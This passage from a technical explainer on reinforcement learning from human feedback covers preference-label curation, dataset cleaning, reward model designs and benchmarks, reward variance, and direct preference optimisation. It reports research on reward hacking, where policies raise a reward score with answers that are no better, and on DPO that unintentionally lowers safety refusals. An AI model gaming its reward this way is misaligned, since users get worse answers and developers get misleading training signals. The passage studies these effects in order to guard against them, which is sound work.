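- The model alone gets 88% of the labels right, and people alone get 84%.
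- Sending only the hard pairs to people gives 93%.
- Sending a random fifth of the pairs to people gives 87%, slightly worse than using no people at all.

If a human label costs 50 cents and an AI label costs 5 cents, either mixture costs $1,400 for 10,000 pairs, compared with $5,000 for human labels alone. All the benefit comes from knowing which pairs are hard. Split votes are one sign of a hard pair, but a model that lacks a fact may give the same wrong answer every time. Having both kinds of label is also not enough. Lee and colleagues trained on a combination of human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone. Liu and colleagues' survey covers theoretical work from 2026 on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, including conditions that guarantee the combination recovers human preferences.

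### The Skywork-Reward-V2 process

Skywork AI's developers used human labels mainly to guide and check AI labels. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million to train their reward models.

The developers began with a small, varied seed set of answer pairs. For each pair, a language model described the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a user would want from an answer, and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators corrected these descriptions and chose the better answer. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to see whether it worked. They could consult AI models but had to make the decision themselves. The developers trained the reward model on the pairs labelled by AI, called the silver set, and tested it on the human-verified pairs, called the gold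 set.

The developers then repeated a loop eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set.
2. They searched a pool of unverified pairs for ones resembling the gold pairs on which the reward model did badly.
3. For each pair they found, they retrieved similar gold pairs and put them in the judging prompt as examples. Several language models then voted on the label, first within each model and then across models.
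4. They added the new labels to the silver set, and fresh human labels to the gold set.

The number of pairs fetched in the second step depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the correct label:

number fetched = 8, if p ≤ 0.5
number fetched = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

At p = 0.7 the formula gives 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, which is rounded up, so the search fetches three similar pairs. At p = 0.95 it fetches one. Just above 0.5 it fetches four, and at 0.5 or below it fetches eight, so an error brings in twice as many new pairs as a narrow success.

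This is a form of active selection, in which the current model's performance determines which pairs to label next. Selecting by the information formula P(1 − P) would instead choose the pairs with the most even odds. If the reward model gives the correct label a probability of only 5%, that method would pass over the pair because the model is confident, even though it is wrong. The Skywork rule would retrieve eight more pairs like it, but someone must first establish the correct label.

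After eight rounds, the developers had about 1 million pairs, and the rest of the process ran without people. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the developers kept the pair unchanged. If not, the language models judged it again, with similar gold pairs as examples. The developers also trained a separate reward model on human-verified pairs alone. As a further filter, they kept pairs whose original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check with no new labelling. Such filters reduce labelling work, but they miss any mistake that the original label and the reward models share.

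### More pairs or better labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues separated the effect of quantity from that of curation using an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the seed data. Adding curated pairs kept raising its average score on several benchmarks. About 290,000 of the curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

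They tested the parts of the curation separately, using only the first round because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over plain AI labelling, so the examples provide some of the benefit of human work, though less than half, with little effort.

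A second test shows that the human advantage depended heavily on how people worked:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over the seed model (71.0) |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written description and guideline as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Search engines, AI assistants and the full procedure as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each row comes from a different batch of pairs, and a check beforehand found that the batches differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain in the first row is therefore too small to show that unaided people beat the AI judges. The labels that made a clear difference came from people who looked things up, ran code and used AI help. A developer who buys quick human judgments to replace AI labels might gain very little.

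### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

Many developers start with a finished dataset and want to know which pairs to trust. Yeh and Li built PrefCleanBench to compare 13 cleaning methods on four datasets: Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They used direct preference optimisation to train Llama 3 8B on each original dataset and on each cleaned version. GPT-4o compared answers to 200 prompts from the models trained on cleaned and original data, and a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning scored the answers.

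Some methods ask GPT-4o whether the label is right. Others use reward models, either trained on the dataset itself or taken from a public leaderboard. The rest rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping prompts that touch on many topics and tasks. For most of the methods that look for bad labels, Yeh and Li tried both removing the suspect pairs and flipping their labels. The average reward for four of the options, with higher scores better, was:

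| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove if most of six reward models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of six reward models disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Of the 13 cleaning methods, only removal by majority vote did better than no cleaning on all four datasets. On UltraFeedback, ten of the 13 lowered the average reward.

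Flipping a label assumes that the annotator chose the wrong answer. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged, they found many with poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the product. Flipping the label doesn't fix a poor prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues found no real preference behind ratings of greetings, so both findings support removing such pairs.

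Liu, Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, improved their reward model at every stage by adding discarded pairs back with the labels reversed. Their process had checked labels against human-verified examples, so a rejection may have been better evidence that the other answer was preferable. Flipping labels seems safe only when the check is reliable enough to establish the right label, not just to cast doubt on the existing one.

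Majority-vote removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of eight training algorithms and four datasets. With four other base models, it did so in 11 of 16 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's labels already combine the ratings of several annotators, so there may have been less noise to remove.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the benchmark's results. The benchmark reports GPT-4o's verdicts as a win-tie rate, which counts ties as successes. Two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts each score 65%, so a rate of 65% doesn't prove that cleaning helped. The average reward avoids this problem but varies oddly. Removing the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that all six reward models rejected cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but also removing the pairs that only a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. Label quality alone seems unlikely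 to explain both results, and differences between training runs may explain part of them.

The six models on the committee may also be less independent than they seem. They came from the RewardBench leaderboard, where Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. Related models can make the same mistake and outvote a correct label, and the model that scored the results could share their errors.

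### Filtering by score difference

Lin and colleagues tested a simpler filter. They trained a reward model on the full HH-RLHF training set, measured the absolute difference between the two scores in each pair, and retrained on the pairs with the largest differences. GPT-4 then compared the final policies' answers with the preferred answers in the test set:

| Base model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, best filter | Share of pairs kept |
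|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |

These are the best results from several filter strengths, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit, but filtering beat random samples of the same size at nearly every strength. Keeping the pairs with the smallest differences instead produced reward models that were right less than half the time.

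Lin and colleagues justify the filter by comparing the loss from a single label with the loss that many repeated labels would give. For a pair with score difference d, where people choose the higher-scored answer with probability p, the gap between the two losses is (1 − p) × d. The derivation averages the squares of (1 − p) and d separately and then multiplies the averages, which treats the two factors as unrelated, but under the Bradley–Terry model p rises with d. The gap under that model is 0 for a tie, 0.27 at d = 1, 0.24 at d = 2 and 0.14 at d = 3. Pairs close to a tie have the smallest gap, so the theory does not justify removing them first, and the support for the filter comes from the experiments.

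The experiments don't establish the cause either. The filtered reward models were about as accurate on test pairs as the others, but their "calibrated accuracy" was higher. This metric is calculated from the size of the model's own score differences, so it measures confidence. Larger score differences with the same KL coefficient have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty, which could account for some of the higher win rates.

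A small difference can mean that the answers are equally good, so dropping the pair loses little. It can also mean that the reward model missed a real difference. Two long proofs may look almost identical although one contains a sign error, and a specialist would label that pair without hesitation. The pair may also divide people with firm, opposing views, and the filter then discards evidence of both views. Lin and colleagues found that performance fell when they kept less than about half of the data, and they suspect a similar problem, that the reward model was then learning an oversimplified preference.

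Taking the absolute difference also keeps pairs whose labels may well be wrong, because a pair counts as having a large difference even when the reward model confidently prefers the answer that the annotator rejected. In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) took the direction of the difference into account. They removed pairs for which the starting model favoured the rejected answer and favoured it even more after training on the whole dataset, which suggests that the other labels contradict this one. They removed only some of the pairs with persistently small differences. Together with two changes to the training, this raised win rates by an average of 5.2% on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A label that the rest of the dataset contradicts can still be a minority's real preference, so this filter is no safer for contested questions.

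The Skywork process does the opposite with low-confidence pairs. It looks for more pairs like them and uses human-verified examples to label the new ones. Close pairs are worth keeping if a developer can afford better labels. If not, dropping some of them may be the best option, preferably after checking a sample by hand to see what would be lost.

### Choosing prompts

Reinforcement learning also needs prompts for the policy to answer, and adding more of them may not help. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million at ByteDance and saw no improvement. Their reward came partly from a language model that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, where 0.5 meant equal quality. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but the researchers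 read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references. Those answers had earned their scores through reward hacking, in which the policy finds patterns that raise the reward without improving the answer.

The researchers therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. The policy could still learn from these prompts, and they showed less sign of reward hacking. Keeping 20% or 50% made the results worse. They also changed the order of training, starting with code, then adding mathematics and finally general prompts.

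In a model of about 150 billion parameters, selecting prompts and emphasizing code and mathematics early together raised the overall human evaluation score from 64.4 to 67.6. The score on a hard automated test rose less, from 34.0 to 35.4. Prompt selection alone added 1.1 points on that test, and the early emphasis on code and mathematics added 0.3 overall, with larger gains in those two subjects.

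The order of training follows from how long each type of reward remained useful:

| Source of the reward | How long test scores kept improving |
|---|---|
| Programs that check the answer, such as unit tests | Throughout training |
| A language model comparing the answer with a known solution | To about step 2,800 |
| A language model comparing it with a good sampled answer, or a Bradley–Terry reward model | To about step 2,100 |

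Shen and colleagues rank the rewards in this order for resistance to reward hacking. However, they judged each type on its own tasks, using programs to check code and sampled answers as references for creative writing, so the ranking may partly reflect the tasks. Unit tests can't judge creative writing, so the most resistant reward is unavailable for much of what people ask of a model.

In the same experiments, the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how many edits separated the two most dissimilar ones. Without a known solution, the comparing model gave clearly different scores only when the answers differed a lot in wording. Checking programs, and to a lesser extent the comparing model with a known solution, also gave clearly different scores to nearly identical answers. If a filter drops pairs with small score differences and uses scores from the comparing model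 without a known solution, it could therefore throw out a working program and a broken one that differ by a single character, even though a unit test would label that pair correctly every time.

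## How reward models are built and tested

Developers build reward models in three main ways. A scalar model, the kind behind InstructGPT, takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. A rubric reward comes from a list of criteria for the prompt, which a language model checks against the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt during training, and the work of scoring such a batch depends heavily on the design:

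| Design | Input | Output | Runs needed for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Prompt and one answer | One number | 16, with no text to write |
| Generative | Prompt and usually two answers | An analysis, then a verdict | 120 to compare every pair |
| Rubric | Prompt, one answer and criteria | Yes or no for each criterion | About 120, at 7.5 criteria per prompt |

Scalar models take little compute, but they don't explain their scores. Their training loss also compares only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't set a common baseline for scores across prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that differences between prompts account for 0.45 to 0.64 of the variation in scores from four reward models. In three of the four, prompts with high average scores also tended to get high scores for an empty reply. A developer who keeps every answer above a fixed score is therefore choosing answers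 partly by their prompts.

A generative reward model can work through a calculation before choosing between answers, and developers can read its analysis. However, it has to write a long text for every verdict. Comparing each of 16 answers with one fixed answer, instead of with all the others, cuts the number of runs from 120 to 16.

### Turning a rubric into a score

Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion j a weight w and a result c, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't:

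reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake have a weight of 0.9. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as passing a unit test.

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. Suppose answer A works out the 780 and recommends giving all of it, while answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation. A slightly shortened version of the rubric scores them as follows:

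| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why to correct only partially | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognises the acidosis as severe | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 4.6 in total | 2.0 / 4.6 = 0.43 | 2.6 / 4.6 = 0.57 |

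The ranking is right, but an answer recommending five times the reference dose still gets three-quarters of the safe answer's score. A developer who wants a dangerous dose to fail outright has to add a rule for it. Another option, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating from 1 to 10. This needs only 16 runs for 16 answers and did best overall in their experiments, but it makes the reason for a score harder to trace.

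They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and tested it on another 1,000. The rubric rewards here all used implicit aggregation:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge rates it against a reference answer | 31.7% |
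| Rubric from a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer. HealthBench also favours rubrics because it scores answers with them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7%. None of these comparisons includes a reward model trained on preference pairs, so they cannot show that rubrics are better than the usual scalar design.

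The choice of weights mattered little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8% in a separate test, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts also did poorly, because it missed what each prompt required. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that combined rubrics for open-ended questions with verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer, and got better results than with either alone.

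### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reward models are less likely to have seen already. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

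Malik and colleagues tested over 100 reward models. The table compares a scalar model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, with Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge:

| Domain | Prompts | What the model must recognise | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule, such as not using the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
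| Mathematics | 183 | A correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Suitable compliance or refusal | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | An answer that stays on the question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | All the valid answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The judge is ahead only in mathematics. The average counts each domain equally, so one prompt about precise instructions affects it three times as much as one about focus. There are only 160 prompts about precise instructions, so a model's score on them has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

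When the benchmark was released, leading models scored below 40% on precise instructions and below 70% on mathematics, and models that led the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower than they had there. The Skywork model's score of 84.1 comes from a revised edition of the paper, because Skywork released the model after the benchmark first appeared. That score was still among the best in a comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026). *Skill-RM*'s own method, a judge with 122 billion parameters, scored 82.9 but beat the Skywork model on JudgeBench, 85.2 to 80.0.

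Rubrics do less well on such benchmarks than Gunjal and colleagues' results might suggest. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learns its rubrics from data, whereas simpler methods ask a model to write them. It averaged 87.2 on three benchmarks, against 87.0 for the judge without rubrics, 78.5 for a judge with self-written rubrics and 90.3 for a scalar Skywork model. On RewardBench 2, it beat the Skywork model on precise instructions (81.9 to 64.1) but trailed it on safety (72.4 to 96.7). *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter judge's average over five RewardBench 2 domains fell from 57.0 to 50.6 when it used its own rubrics, and returned to 57.0 with rubrics from a stronger model. A rubric seems to help most when it adds information the judge lacks, or when the prompt sets explicit conditions to check.

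An average score can also hide the loss of a single ability. In *VERA* (2026), further training without a safety objective lowered the safety accuracy of 8-billion-parameter judges on RewardBench 2 from 81% to 50%, even though they improved in the benchmark's other domains.

### Lineage and PPO training

Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose.

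With PPO, by contrast, the benchmark could identify the weakest reward models, but above that level a higher score brought no clear gain. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 of a version trained by direct preference optimisation.

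Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy came from the Tulu line, so sharing the Llama 3.1 base model was not enough. Changing the KL coefficient did not close the gap. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO, but the starting model mattered more. The experiment covers only one policy and does not show why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the finished reward model.

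### A perfect ranking with almost equal scores

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is ideal for it. PPO also uses the distances between scores, which determine how strongly each update favours one answer over another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies these distances through reward variance, the variance of the scores across the current policy's answers to one prompt.

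Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often, and two reward models score them:

| | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 2 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Answer C | 1 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Answer D | 0 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0005 | 0.085 |

Model 2 wrongly ranks B above A. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, true quality at first improves at a rate proportional to the covariance between true quality and the reward model's score. That covariance is 0.025 for model 1 and 0.25 for model 2, so training with model 2, the less accurate model, initially improves quality ten times as fast. With long enough training and no KL penalty, the policy would end up choosing A, the best answer, under model 1 and B under model 2.

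If these were the only answers, a developer could fix the problem by multiplying model 1's scores by ten. This is harder when the reward model gives widely varying scores to answers the policy never writes and similar scores to those it does write. Rescaling by the overall spread then leaves the differences between the policy's own answers small. The same reward model may separate another policy's answers well, so the best reward model depends on the policy. This could partly explain why lineage matters, although neither paper tests the connection.

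Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth, for example, makes this minimum time ten times as long. To test the idea, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models on the same scale. ArmoRM, a published reward model, served as the gold reward. They also made a compressed copy of it that kept the ranking and shrank the differences:

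| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed copy raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For roughly the first two epochs (passes over the prompts), training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed model, and Razin and colleagues don't suggest that accuracy does harm. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the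 gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more in longer training runs. The gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies, and sometimes fell. High variance also doesn't help if the reward model scores worse responses higher. In a second experiment, a public reward model with a RewardBench score of only 65.4 had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but not the largest increase in the gold reward.

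### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two generative judges can have nearly the same accuracy and lead to opposite results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-14B as the judge in one run and RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, in the other. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of science, code, instruction-following and general requests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

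| Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 pairs | 20.1% | 36.7% |

The RewardBench 2 figures are not comparable with Skywork's 84.1 because Lai and colleagues split each prompt into pairs, where guessing scores 50%, and left out the Ties subset. A judge with 88% accuracy on pairs would rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones only 68% of the time if its errors were independent.

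In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer sympathises and gives advice in a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge picks the first answer, citing its bullets. The verdict is right, and the policy isn't trained on the explanation, but a judge that really relies on bullets will also reward them in a bad answer. Bad answers with bullets may be rare in the benchmark, but training with such a judge encourages the policy to write more of them.

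To detect these cases, Lai and colleagues compared each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the references and also made the comparisons, so the measure may favour judges that reason as Gemini does. The share of verdicts that were both correct and supported by a matching reason correlated with the trained policy's performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. These correlations come from only a few judges, several of which the researchers had trained.

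Their training results are stronger evidence. When they trained Qwen3-14B with a reward for correct verdicts only, its HelpSteer3 accuracy rose to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their own method, which gives a reward only when both the verdict and the reason are right, lowered that share to 29.2%. They then used the judges to train policies. The average policy score rose from 53.9 before training to 59.4 with the verdict-only judge and 61.7 with the judge trained by their method. The untrained Qwen3-14B judge led to a score of 59.1, so training the judge on verdicts alone added only 0.3 points.

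### Values inherited from pretraining

The starting model also influences which of two acceptable answers a reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 10 leading reward models scored the words in their vocabularies as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than models built on Meta's Llama. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher. On average, the Gemma models' ten top-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

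The same difference appears in the probabilities that the original pretrained models give to these words. To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. The two models became close only with roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs. Models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs, and a published pair of Gemma and Llama reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000. The developers of that pair used a method that preserves more of the original language model, which may have kept the difference from shrinking.

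Most of this evidence concerns one-word answers, and the study did not train policies to see how far the difference carries over to their ordinary replies. The study does show that a team can unintentionally choose between values when it picks a base model. An accuracy benchmark would not reveal this, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer.

### What to measure before training

The most relevant test set is made up of the policy's own answers to the prompts it will train on. With 400 labelled pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is small enough to tell 70% from 80% but not from 72%. A team should report accuracy separately for each kind of task and label extra pairs where errors would have serious consequences.

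The team can use the same prompts to check whether the reward model gives clearly different scores to the policy's answers to a single prompt. They can sample 16 answers to each prompt, score them, and compare the spread within prompts with the spread across the whole set. If most of the variation is between prompts, the policy may learn slowly from the reward model. If the spread within prompts is large, the team can use the labelled pairs to check whether the better answer gets the higher score when the gap is large.

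For a generative judge, the team should also read a sample of the explanations behind its correct verdicts. They should test a rubric on deliberately bad answers that meet most of its criteria, like the overdose in the bicarbonate example. If the candidate reward models come from different base models, the team can compare their scores on pairs where both answers are acceptable but express different values.

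The final test is a pilot run with the two or three best candidates. People or a separate gold reward should judge the results, because the training reward rose even as the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The pilot also has to be long enough, because in Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on a proxy was ahead of training on the gold reward for the first couple of epochs but later fell behind.

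## Training directly on comparisons without a reward model

A developer can avoid building a reward model by training the policy directly on the preference pairs. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Lambert credits SLiC-HF as an earlier method, but it never caught on. DPO keeps PPO's penalised objective and the Bradley–Terry model, and combines them into a single loss.

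### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the optimal policy for a given reward, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

An answer's score is therefore β times the log of how much more probable the optimal policy makes it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula:

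P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and applies the same logistic loss that a reward model uses. If A is the preferred answer, then:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

We can check this with the two-answer prompt from the first section. With rewards of 1 and 0, equal starting odds and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The implied rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. Both are lower than the original rewards by log Z = 0.62, but their difference is still 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping this constant loses nothing important, because two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy.

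Each training step widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, but it does not always make the preferred answer more likely. The update is weighted by how badly the implied rewards order the pair. At the start, both implied rewards are 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight rises to 0.88 if the rejected answer is ahead by 2 and falls to 0.12 if the preferred answer is ahead by 2. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

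DPO needs no reward model, no value function and no sampling during training. The program runs two existing answers through the policy and the reference model, compares four log-probabilities and computes an exact gradient. Lambert thinks the most important effect of such methods is that they make it easier to experiment. However, the policy learns only from answers already in the dataset and gets no feedback on what it would write itself.

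### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected answer. Suppose training at β = 0.1 lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 7. The gap is 5, so the loss falls from 0.69 to −log σ(0.5) = 0.47, but the preferred answer is now e⁻², or 14%, as likely as before. Raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and lowering the rejected answer's by 3 would give the same loss. Probabilities add up to 1, so when both answers become less likely, answers outside the pair become more likely.

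Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They reproduced it in a very simple setting, training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

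This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the network's representation of the text so far. A DPO step moves this representation towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and one coordinate measures how negative a word is, with 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". A step of size 1 changes the representation by 2 − 3 = −1 along this coordinate, which changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained 1 on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has gained 4 on "No".

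For longer answers, the researchers derived a similarity score. They add up the network's representations along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, with scores that differed between groups. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, but gained probability in the groups with low scores. The number of edits between two answers, a measure suggested by earlier work, did not predict these changes.

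The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, sampled two answers to each prompt and marked refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal was the only goal of this training and the answers came from the models themselves, so neither a trade-off with helpfulness nor old data from another model can explain the drop.

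Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the drop returned when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the probability of the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer generally had lower similarity scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, so a developer who wants more refusals should look for such mixed pairs.

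Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless in ordinary instruction-following, since DPO often improves it. Monitoring displacement also takes little extra computation, because the training program already computes the log-probability of every preferred answer. Testing the model on a separate set of unsafe prompts shows whether refusals are falling.

### Changing the loss

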